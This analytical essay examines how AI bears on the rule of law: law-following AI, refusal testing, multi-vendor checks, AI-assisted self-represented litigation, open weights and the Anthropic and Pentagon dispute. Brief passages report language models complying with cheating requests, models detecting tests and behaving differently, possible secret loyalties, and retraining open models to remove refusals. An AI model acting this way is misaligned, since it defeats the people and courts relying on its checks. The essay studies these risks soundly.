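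The best reply is to have a legislature write the section of a model's constitution that overrides the rest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that every AI model could in principle be required to have a constitution that opens with such a section, and Kolt suggests that the section could be about obeying the law. Having a legislature write it would also partly answer Thayer's complaint that companies keep a private veto over lawful operations, since the legislature would have decided what the systems must refuse.

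### If the government wants the limits removed

A government might demand a version of an AI system without limits on what it will do. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists as a worrying trend that the government has tried to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against government misuse of their systems. The US government has penalised Anthropic over its limits on military use. A company's written rules also may not cover every model it trains. Anthropic's constitution applies to the Claude models it offers for general use, and the company acknowledges that it has trained some specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution.

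O'Keefe and colleagues propose a statute requiring an agency to show that an AI agent reached a minimum score on tests of law-following before using it in a sensitive role. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) likewise want verification that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before they are given government power. Courts could also cancel official decisions that came from an AI henchman, and Congress could require the government to run its agents only on computer chips that reject uncertified agents.

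These measures would make a plan to misuse AI harder to hide and easier to challenge early. A president who wanted AI systems that would obey unlawful orders would first have to break a law about testing and purchasing, probably months before giving such an order. During that time, purchasing officers could refuse to buy the systems, a losing bidder could sue, and Congress could withhold the money. But Congress would have to pass the statute, and human officials would have to enforce it. The proposal therefore depends on people's willingness to refuse at the time of purchase, even if AI systems do the refusing later.

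O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of the simpler policy of keeping AI agents out of government, though they don't rule it out for some roles. They argue that citizens would miss out on faster services, regulators might need trusted AI systems to supervise private ones, and the government might abandon its caution once foreign rivals had pulled ahead. They admit that their own testing requirement could also slow adoption, and they have not yet shown how to prevent this.

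### Replacing the other things officials do

Officials restrain a president by exposing wrongdoing as well as by refusing unlawful orders. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that the public learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. Government AI systems will be built to keep secrets, so officials may give them the most controversial work. The systems can also act so quickly that the harm is done before a judge can stop it. When they act online, it may be hard to prove that a government system was responsible.

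O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter respond mostly with research questions. They ask whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically, report abuses to Congress, send committees updates in real time and answer subpoenas. They also ask whether another AI system could audit it without revealing secrets, and whether people whose rights a government AI violated should be able to sue the federal government for damages.

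Automatic compliance is probably the most useful of these ideas for someone like the truck owner. It would send a judge's order to the pound as an instruction, which neither an overloaded government lawyer nor a stubborn police chief could delay. But software that releases a truck whenever it receives a court order will attract forgers, so it would need a secure connection to the court to confirm that the order came from there. If the police department controlled that connection, the chief could still block the order.

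Automatic reports to Congress would be a bigger change from what developers do now. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks Claude to rule out, for now, reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust Claude's judgment enough and a mistake could do serious harm. Claude can refuse to take part, but its refusal alone won't inform a judge or a journalist of the request. A law that specified which committee receives reports and which kinds of order must be reported would leave less to the model's judgment. The law would still achieve little if the committee's majority supported the president and ignored the reports.

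O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether designers of military AI systems should build in legal limits that commanders cannot easily override, and whether an adversary could exploit those limits. An enemy who knew what made a system refuse might be able to provoke a refusal during a lawful operation. Stronger protection against commanders who would break the law also makes it harder for a lawful commander to correct a limit when it goes wrong.

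### Buying from several developers

Kolt's worry about agents that share one model's mistakes, which he calls a "legal monoculture", applies to any government whose agencies all use the same model. Defenders of a single model can reply that one update can also correct a mistake everywhere, whereas a thousand clerks who misread a statute need retraining one by one. This is a real advantage for honest mistakes that somebody notices, but it doesn't help much if the people in charge want to keep the mistake.

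Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers to reduce such risks. How well this works depends on how the government combines the systems. As an invented example, suppose three developers each sell a system that obeys 10% of unlawful orders and refuses 2% of lawful ones, and that the systems make mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Unlawful order goes ahead | Lawful order is blocked |
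|---|---|---|
| One system decides | 10% | 2% |
| All three must agree to act | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Any two must agree to act | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| The official may use whichever one agrees | 27.1% | Almost never |

A government that buys AI systems from three developers and lets a police chief take his order to each in turn is less protected against unlawful orders than a government with one supplier. Having several suppliers helps only if more than one system must accept an order. Requiring any two of the three to accept it blocks more unlawful orders and fewer lawful ones than using a single system, though the government would have to pay for three systems and trust three companies with its secrets.

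The calculation also assumes that the systems make different mistakes. If all three always went wrong on the same orders, every row would show 10% and 2%. Developers train their models on many of the same statutes and cases, and two suppliers may build their products on the same base model. A government should therefore compare the systems' answers on the same set of orders before counting them as separate checks.

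### Testing whether a system will refuse

There is some evidence that AI systems refuse less often than people do. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, participants could earn money by having an agent cheat for them, in one case by underreporting income for tax. When participants asked for outright cheating, human agents usually refused, while language models usually complied. Explicit warnings against cheating in that task reduced the models' compliance but seldom eliminated it. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and little was at stake, so the results don't show how often a current model would obey an unlawful order from a government, but they suggest that developers can't assume a model will refuse.

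Kolt describes newer tests of whether AI agents will engage in insider trading, write deceptive marketing or infringe copyright. Telling an agent to comply with the relevant law can improve its behaviour in some of these tests, but Kolt gives no figures. Good results on these tests would also be only weak evidence of how the same agent would respond to an order to detain a president's opponent.

Even a perfect score on the right kind of test would leave some doubt. If a system refuses all 1,000 unlawful orders in a test, the testers can be 95% confident that it would obey fewer than about 0.3% of orders of the same kind. That rate might be low enough for everyday misconduct, but a leader planning a coup would look for a kind of order the testers had left out.

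A more serious problem is that AI models can often tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently, as Kolt notes. If they do, even a million refusals in tests would be little evidence of how a system behaves in use. A developer could also have given the system a secret loyalty that no ordinary test would trigger.

Kolt suggests using advanced AI systems to check whether other AI systems comply with the law, though he doesn't consider this easy or free of risk. Governments could also keep records of how a system responds to real orders and let a court-appointed examiner inspect them. These records would reveal misconduct only after it happened, which might be soon enough to stop a gradual abuse but could be too late to stop a coup.

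Supporters can fairly reply that nobody can verify a human recruit's disposition either. Armies and police forces can only check recruits' backgrounds and have them swear an oath. But they recruit thousands of different people, so being wrong about one rarely decides how the whole force will act. An agency that replaces most of its staff with one model would need much stronger evidence about that model than it needed about any single recruit.

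## The view that wide access to AI puts enforcement in more hands

Software that refuses unlawful orders protects the truck's owner only if the police department buys it and leaves it on. People who hold the last of the five views also want her to have her own capable AI system. She could use it to find the law on seized vehicles, write to the police, file a claim and track their response, without relying on someone in the government to refuse an order. If millions of people could do the same, the law might have more enforcers than before, even after AI had replaced many officials.

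### What gets cheaper for the truck's owner

Someone with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, represent herself or give up. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) model this choice in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, where AI lowers the cost of drafting. The table applies a simplified version of their model to the truck, using invented figures, including $30 an hour for the owner's time.

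| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right law and court | 15 hours | 1 hour |
| Drafting the claim and checking it | 15 hours | 3 hours |
| Writing to the police and their lawyers | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Attending the hearing | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Fees for filing and serving the claim | $300 | $300 |
| Total | $1,500 | $600 |

AI could plausibly reduce the work of drafting a simple claim. In an example from the National Center for State Courts' *GenAI revolutionizing court filings*, a chatbot drafts a petition for a homeowner who paid a contractor $25,000 for work he never did, and she could file it with minor changes.

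Suppose a lawyer would charge $3,000 and win 60% of the time, and the owner would win 30% of the time on her own. If representing herself costs *c*, that is her best choice when the truck's value lies between

*c*/0.3 and (3,000 − *c*)/(0.6 − 0.3).

Without AI, *c* is $1,500 and both limits are $5,000, so she gives up on a truck worth less than that and hires a lawyer for one worth more. With AI, *c* is $600 and the limits are $2,000 and $8,000. Owners of trucks worth $2,000 to $5,000 are clearly better off, because they would otherwise have given up their trucks. Owners of trucks worth $5,000 to $8,000 save on fees, but their chance of getting the truck back falls by half. If owners without lawyers won less than 12% of the time instead of 30%, a claim would not be worth bringing even at $600, and AI would change nothing.

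AI could help at other steps too. Bressette might have learned from it to bring a civil suit before the towing company sold his truck. It could draft an order with a compliance deadline, which the Florida judge left out, and a contempt motion to file the day after the deadline. It could also search a year of police auction notices and find forty other owners in the same position, who might then bargain with the city together. But the towing company would still want its $14,000, and the owner would still need an officer to hand over the keys, or a judge willing to compel the officer and someone to carry out the judge's order.

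### People who sue without a lawyer

Americans without lawyers have begun to sue much more often. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, leaving out those brought by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. By the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%, and the number of such cases had risen from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Another 29,323 were filed in 2026 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. Patent and securities cases showed very little growth.

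Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused this, since everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues come somewhat closer to proof by comparing these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts, on the reasonable assumption that chatbots are harder to use in prison. Self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the petitions, or by 5.7 after adjustment for earlier trends. Zhang and both coauthors work for a company that publishes legal-AI benchmarks, but their court results do not depend on those benchmarks.

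Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 complaints, some of them written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark they cited for the detector did not include legal text, and that such tools too often flag writing by people who are not native English speakers. The older complaints largely answer the first objection, because they were legal documents that almost nobody could have written with a chatbot. They do less to answer the second, because the sample contained relatively few complaints by people without lawyers. State courts, which hear nearly all American cases, may have changed even more. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a Stanford study that found signs of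 AI writing in over a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection.

A clear example of ordinary people using AI to make officials act comes from Vermont. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports that self-represented filings in the federal court there rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year. Almost all the new ones asked a judge to order the immigration service to decide a stalled application for a green card or citizenship. Online guides told applicants to draft the complaint with Microsoft Copilot, pay a freelance lawyer $150 to review it, and file in Vermont because its court was considered fast. With the $405 federal filing fee, an applicant could sue the agency for about $555, far less than most lawyers would charge to handle the case.

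### Whether they win

It is much less clear that these people get what they sue for. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs for typical features of AI prose, such as very even sentence lengths. Among recent complaints not written on standard court forms, those with these features cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the judgments in the AI-like group and 8.4% in the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

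This doesn't show that AI made anyone's complaint worse. People whose cases are so weak that every lawyer turns them down may be especially likely to ask a chatbot. The comparison also covers only cases that have ended, and hopeless cases tend to end first.

Self-represented plaintiffs also did badly before chatbots. They lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Those odds would be a reason for the truck's owner to give up, except that judgments leave out the result she would probably like best, the police returning the truck before trial. Among cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that outright wins stayed below 1%, while settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. The settled share of these cases hardly changed, so AI doesn't seem to have improved anyone's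 odds. But several hundred more people settled each quarter, and they got something if the settlements were worth having, though Shah and Levy's data do not show how much.

Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after chatbots became available, so the newcomers are not mainly the poorest people either. However, 79.4% of the AI-like complaints came from people who had not appeared in his sample before, compared with 70.2% of the other complaints, which counts against the idea that a few habitual litigants wrote most of the AI-like ones.

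### Invented cases and crowded courts

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) explains that people without lawyers are the least able to catch this, because they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that chatbots make up cases. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports at least 1,000 incidents in which lawyers submitted fabricated citations. Judges have responded with heavier sanctions, so a truck owner who relies on a chatbot in a case against the police could end up owing the department money.

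Real citations can also be irrelevant. A Washington state judge quoted in Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* had to tell a man that his document described the law accurately but that none of it was relevant to his case. She used to see one or two motions from a person without a lawyer, but now, she said, "they can file 10 motions in 20 minutes".

In the federal courts that Shah and Levy could follow closely, docket entries from the first six months of self-represented cases rose by 158%. By a rough calculation, about a third of that growth came from more activity in each case and the rest from more cases. Cases are not yet taking longer. But Congress sets the number of federal judges, so if filings keep rising, each claimant will eventually wait longer or get less of a judge's attention. Opponents also pay more, and they are not always powerful. Lawyers told Futurism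 (*MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*) that large numbers of AI-written motions had raised some clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands.

A chatbot also doesn't help people who never answer a lawsuit. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) therefore studied AI that helps courts, in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They audited 188 debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court had ruled for the creditor by default. The court should not have ruled for the creditor in 4% of them, and should have awarded less in 10%. When 66 law students reviewed such files, an AI system that quoted the original documents cut their errors on some legal requirements by up to 62%. If courts adopted such checks, some debtors would keep money they did not owe even if they never responded to the lawsuit.

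### Opponents with better systems

The evidence on what happens when the other side has better AI is only indirect. Parties with lawyers also make 23% more docket entries per case than before. This suggests that their lawyers use AI too, though some of the extra entries may be replies to the extra motions. According to Zhang and colleagues, law firms with lower revenue per lawyer report using AI more, so the most expensive firms do not appear to have gained an advantage by adopting it. The best system in an October 2026 test of long legal tasks fully completed only about a quarter of them.

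Shah and Levy even worry about the reverse problem, in which government agencies receive cheap filings faster than they can answer them. This somewhat supports the view that wide access helps people check officials. The advantage may be temporary, because an agency can buy the same tools and run far more copies. If AI lets both the truck's owner and the city write ten times as many motions for the same money, the city can still outspend her by as much as before. She gains mainly if she needs only one good claim and the city has no good answer to it.

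### How far ahead the leaders are

These results come from a period when anyone could use AI systems close to the best available. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, were about four months behind the leading models. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks.

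Both estimates have limits. Epoch's averages many abilities, and the institute's covers two models in one field. A model can also match another's test scores and still be less reliable on long tasks. Neither estimate can include a model that its developer has kept entirely private.

The spring and summer estimates may now be too low, especially for cyber tasks, because the leading models have also improved since then. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and classed it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. By the end of that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Converting that gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first scored about 46 on the same version of the index.

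A model that lags by a few months can be much less capable. In mid-2026, Anthropic and the UK institute both estimated that the length of task the best systems can complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks half as long, and a model seven months behind can complete tasks about 30% as long.

This hardly matters for the truck, because last spring's models can already draft the claim. It matters much more if someone can use a short lead to do something irreversible. An attacker who can take over an army's drones in June gains a great deal even if everyone can defend against the same attack by October.

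### Developers who choose their users

Developers sometimes withhold their strongest systems from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to about 50 vetted partners. This was meant to give the organisations that maintain important software time to fix those flaws before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI restricted Astra more narrowly. It opened the model to paying customers in stages, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

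OpenAI's approach is easier to reconcile with wide access. The truck's owner doesn't need to hack anyone, so Astra's refusals don't hinder her. Anthropic withheld its whole model, including whatever help the model could have given people with legal claims.

The political scientist Allison Stanger accepts that Anthropic's decision may have been responsible, but she objects that one private firm made it alone, with no public deliberation and nobody to hold it to account. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) also criticises the government's response. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models, chosen by classified tests. A small hospital or town council outside the favoured group can't find out why it was left out. The federal government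 can also see the best systems before the people who may need to sue it do.

### The argument over open weights

Open-weight models avoid this problem, since no company can take back a model that people have already downloaded. A legal-aid office could keep using one even if its supplier went bankrupt or gave in to a hostile government. Outside researchers can also study the model directly, though they might still miss a well-hidden secret loyalty.

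But nobody can take an open model back from criminals either, and anyone with enough skill can train it not to refuse. Wide access therefore conflicts with law-following AI. A police chief whose approved system refused to sell the truck could download an open model and remove its refusals.

Supporters reply that defenders get the same tools as attackers, which is only partly reassuring for cyber tasks. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the same software, an AI system finds a flaw in it, and 950 of them install the fix within a month. An attacker with the same AI system can still exploit the flaw at the other 50. Legal claims are different because someone who brings a bad claim has to convince a judge before taking anyone's property.

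It would make sense, then, to spread the ability to draft legal claims widely and to guard the ability to break into hospital computers. Stanger proposes something like this, called "tiering", in which people would have to prove who and where they are to use the most dangerous capabilities, and everything else would stay open. A company can do this with a model it runs on its own computers. It is very hard with open weights, because a single download contains all of a model's abilities and nobody checks who runs it at home. Developers could try to leave dangerous abilities out, but finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skills as finding one to exploit it.

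Much of the disagreement is about how far open models should lag behind the leading systems. A lag of a few months gives hospitals time to fix the security flaws that the leading systems find, but it also gives whoever controls those systems an advantage for that time. People who mainly fear criminals would prefer a longer lag than people who mainly fear the leading companies or governments. A lag of four months could be too short for hospitals to fix the flaws and still long enough for whoever controls the leading systems to carry out a coup.

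### Taking your records with you

Even someone with several good AI systems to choose from may find it hard to leave the one she uses. Suppose the truck's owner has worked on her case with one company's chatbot for three months. It holds the police notices, her drafts and a record of every call to the pound. If the company then signed a contract with the police and its chatbot stopped answering questions about suing them, she would have to start again with another chatbot.

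Stanger wants users to be able to move this accumulated context to another provider, the way they can keep a phone number when they change carriers. She thinks this portability is what turns the rest of her proposals into rights. It would also make peer enforcement easier. The bakers Ann and Ben each had to give up a year's profit to boycott the miller, but a customer who can switch without losing anything needs far less encouragement to join a boycott.

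Portability helps only if a better alternative exists. If every leading developer had signed the same contract with the police, the owner could take her file to any of them and get the same refusal. She could then fall back on running an open-weight model on her own computer, which is becoming more practical. Stanger mentions a chip from Nvidia and Microsoft, due in laptops this autumn, that can run a model with 120 billion parameters. She adds that an AI agent on someone's own machine is still under its maker's control if the maker writes its permissions and can change them.

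She would go further and have public libraries and other local bodies run small AI systems under their own rules. She would start with 100 to 150 institutions, which she estimates would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* gives reasons to doubt community-run AI in general. Someone has to pay for the computers, set common standards and settle disputes, it argues, and the people who turn up to govern such projects are often activists and professionals rather than a fair sample of those affected. It recommends relying instead on existing institutions that can refuse independently, such as medical licensing boards, insurers and the officials who buy software, but acknowledges that none of them can undo the concentration of frontier capability in a few companies.

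For legal claims, a useful institution of this kind might be a law-school clinic or legal-aid group that checks what a chatbot has drafted, as the freelance lawyers in Vermont did for $150. People can now produce a claim much more easily than they can tell whether it is any good. *From Process to Evidence*, a 2026 paper on when to rely on legal AI, found no apparent research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI legal writing. Until someone shows that they can, an hour of a lawyer's time would probably help the truck's owner more than an AI model four months newer.

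## Why those who hold force obey courts

An hour with a good lawyer may win the truck's owner a judgment, but the police still have the truck, and they are armed. They usually return it anyway. One explanation is that coercive power is dispersed, so a sheriff or federal agent may confront a police chief who defies a judge. Another is that officials obey because their colleagues, their lawyers and the public expect it and would treat a refusal as a scandal. Obeying may also serve the department's interests. Police need judges to sign warrants and convict the people they arrest, so they gain little by teaching the public to ignore judges.

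These explanations predict different things when the losing side commands the people who would have to enforce the judgment, as the federal government does whenever it loses in federal court. If officials obeyed only because others could force them to, the government would disobey whenever it liked. If they obey because people expect them to, the government should mostly obey without any threat, until people stop expecting it. If the government follows its own interest, it should obey orders that do little harm to that interest and delay complying with those that do more.

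### From the order to the marshals

In 1788, Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 78 that the courts would be the least dangerous branch because they control neither the sword nor the purse. The essay was part of a series urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. Courts, he wrote, have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and they need the executive's help even to put their judgments into effect. Hamilton wanted to reassure people who feared judges, but his argument also implies that someone who wins a case against the executive depends on the executive to carry out the judgment.

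When a federal judge rules against an agency, she often issues an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. The agency can appeal and ask for a stay, which suspends the order during the appeal. Without a stay, the agency has to obey, even if its lawyers are sure the judge is wrong. Many disputes end here, because the lawyers tell the officials what the order requires and the officials do it.

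If an agency or official disobeys a court order, the party that won the order can ask the judge to hold them in contempt. The judge has to find that the order was clear and that they broke it. Civil contempt is meant to make someone comply, so the judge can impose a fine that grows every day, or have an official detained, until they obey.

Criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened, so obeying late doesn't cancel it. The judge asks federal prosecutors to bring the case and appoints another lawyer if they decline. But the president can pardon anyone who is convicted. In August 2017 Donald Trump pardoned Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff whom a judge had just convicted of criminal contempt. A court had ordered Arpaio's deputies to stop detaining people merely on suspicion of being in the country illegally, but the deputies continued.

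If an official ignores the fine and won't come to court, the judge needs someone to bring him in. That is normally the job of the US Marshals Service, which protects federal judges and has a statutory duty to carry out their lawful orders. But the service is part of the Department of Justice. The president appoints the marshal for each district with the Senate's consent, and the attorney general supervises the service. If a judge ordered the arrest of a cabinet secretary, the attorney general might tell the marshals not to carry out an order that the statute requires them to carry out. The rules of federal procedure let a judge appoint someone else to deliver certain orders, but that person would have little chance of getting past the secretary's bodyguards.

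Dispersed force is a better explanation for why a city police department obeys a judge than for why the federal government does. In Little Rock, the president sent the army to support a judge, but no larger army could support a judge against the federal government.

### The order that Jackson did not defy

The best-known story of a president ignoring the Supreme Court is probably wrong. Georgia had convicted two missionaries, Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler, of living in Cherokee territory without a state licence and sentenced them to four years' hard labour. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land and reversed the conviction. President Andrew Jackson supposedly replied that Chief Justice John Marshall had made his decision and could now enforce it.

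Historians doubt that Jackson said this. The newspaper editor Horace Greeley printed the line in 1864, nineteen years after Jackson's death. Jackson also had no order to defy, because the Court had addressed its ruling to a Georgia court. The Court adjourned before it could respond to Georgia's refusal and was not due to sit again until January 1833. Jackson did write, in a letter of April 1832, that the decision had "fell still born" because the Court could not make Georgia yield. He was describing, with some satisfaction, the same weakness that Hamilton had described.

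The missionaries were released because the politics changed. In November 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders, and Jackson threatened to use force against the state. He could not comfortably do that while Georgia defied a federal court with his approval, and he didn't want Georgia to side with South Carolina. His allies pressed for a settlement. Worcester and Butler dropped their case, and Georgia's governor freed them in January 1833.

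Self-interest explains this episode better than respect for courts does, and self-interest protected only the people whose imprisonment had become inconvenient. The ruling was about the Cherokees' land, but they had nothing Jackson needed. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the Cherokees still in the region to leave, and thousands died.

### Contempt without punishment

Modern federal agencies obey courts much more often than Georgia did, although judges almost never punish them. In *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), the law professor Nicholas Parrillo found that federal judges were willing to hold agencies in contempt, and that some also tried to impose fines or jail. Higher courts blocked these penalties in all but a few minor cases, sometimes at the last moment. But they avoided saying that the penalties were unlawful, so agencies could never be quite sure they were safe.

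In 2002, for example, a judge held Interior Secretary Gale Norton in contempt during a long dispute over the government's mismanagement of money it held for Native Americans. An appeals court threw out the finding the next year.

Parrillo concluded that contempt works on agencies mainly through shame. The officials and lawyers who run agencies belong to professions whose members expect one another to obey court orders. When a court finds an official in contempt, the official's peers learn that the official broke this norm. Agency lawyers try hard to avoid such a finding, even when they expect no fine.

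This is the strongest evidence for shared expectation, because agencies mostly obey even without force behind the orders. It doesn't fully separate expectation from self-interest. A government lawyer may fear a contempt finding because it would shame her, or because she hopes to join a law firm whose clients will appear before the same judge. Parrillo also found that agencies often negotiate. An agency tells the judge that it needs more time or money, the judge extends the deadline, and a claimant who has won her case may wait years for the remedy.

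Shame works only on people who care what those who respect the court think. An official whose party applauds him for defying a judge may welcome a finding against him, and an official who expects a pardon has less to fear from a criminal case.

Both problems came up after 15 March 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ordered the government not to hand over a group of Venezuelans it was flying out of the country. The planes went on to El Salvador. Boasberg found probable cause for criminal contempt, while the government argued that it had not violated the terms of any binding order. In August, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit outvoted a colleague and threw out Boasberg's finding. The full court later let him resume his inquiry, and further appeals followed. The accused officials showed little sign of shame, but the case otherwise went roughly as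 Parrillo's study would lead one to expect.

### Counting disobedience since January 2025

In July 2025, the *Washington Post* examined 337 lawsuits against the second Trump administration. Judges had ruled against the administration in 165 of them, and in 57 of those 165 cases, about 35%, the newspaper found accusations that officials had defied the ruling or frustrated the court's oversight. The accusations included giving judges false information, withholding evidence and finding new pretexts for actions that a court had blocked. Many came from the plaintiffs, so the 35% doesn't measure how often a judge found such misconduct.

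The other counts come from immigration detention, where detainees ask a judge to release them or stop a transfer. Patrick Schiltz, the Minnesota chief judge who listed 96 violated orders in January 2026, had raised his total to about 210 orders in 143 cases by late February. The U.S. attorney there had disputed the accuracy of the first list. Schiltz did not report how many orders ICE had obeyed, so his list does not show what share of orders the agency violated.

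In February 2026, a senior Justice Department lawyer reviewed 547 detention cases filed in New Jersey over about ten weeks and admitted that the government had violated more than 50 court orders. That is about one violation for every ten cases. The rate per order would be lower, because a case can produce several orders. The government made this count itself and may have missed some violations.

The administration says it obeys the courts. Trump said in February 2025 that he always abides by their rulings and then appeals. The Justice Department told the New Jersey court that the violations there were unintentional. Other officials have been more combative. Vice President JD Vance wrote that judges "aren't allowed to control the executive's legitimate power", and the Department of Homeland Security called Schiltz an activist judge.

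The New Jersey figures are far better than they would be if the government obeyed only when forced, but worse than they would be if it had a firm habit of obedience. The cases also support the prediction about self-interest, since some of the slowest compliance came where obeying was embarrassing. In March 2025 the government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador despite an immigration judge's order against it, and officials admitted that the deportation was a mistake. The Supreme Court told the government on 10 April to facilitate his release, but he did not return until 6 June, when he faced newly filed criminal charges.

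None of these counts has a reliable baseline from earlier administrations, which also missed deadlines and lost paperwork. The counts show that disobedience is common enough to matter to detainees, but not how much more common it has become.

### Two limits on the use of Claude

The claimants in all these cases had little the government wanted, but Anthropic had a great deal. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes at length the company's dispute with the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself.

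American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Department of Defense's use always ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. These limits were promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. While they were in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

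That autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that surveillance law had not been written with AI's abilities in mind, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

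The department held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. If so, a commander could fairly worry about that. Judge Rita Lin noted in her ruling that the record contains no evidence of any other role for Anthropic in approving operations.

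On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from, while the second implied that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

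### The penalties

President Trump acted before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th. In a social media post, he told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. A caterer that fed soldiers and planned its menus with Claude would have had to give up either its military work or Claude.

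A supply chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier's products from specified government work. Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March, under two statutes. The only explanation in the record was a four-page memorandum Michael had written the day before. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

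Federal agencies quickly obeyed the president's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the government's shared AI service. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, "per POTUS". Lin mentions no official who refused or who asked what law allowed this before complying.

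More than a hundred business customers also told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full penalties would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars overall in 2026.

### A judge whom the government obeyed

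Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, stopping the government from carrying out the two directives and the designation under one of the statutes while the case went on. She did not order anyone to buy Claude, and the department could still move to other suppliers by any lawful route it had had on the morning of 27 February.

The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. In August, Lin recorded that it had been complying with her order for more than five months. She did not need marshals to enforce it, even though the parties it restrained included the commanders of the world's most powerful armed forces.

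On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Anthropic first had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the penalties. Michael's memorandum helped show this, because it stated that the risk had grown when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same penalties on a company that refused its terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had accepted the same limits for two years and had raised no supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

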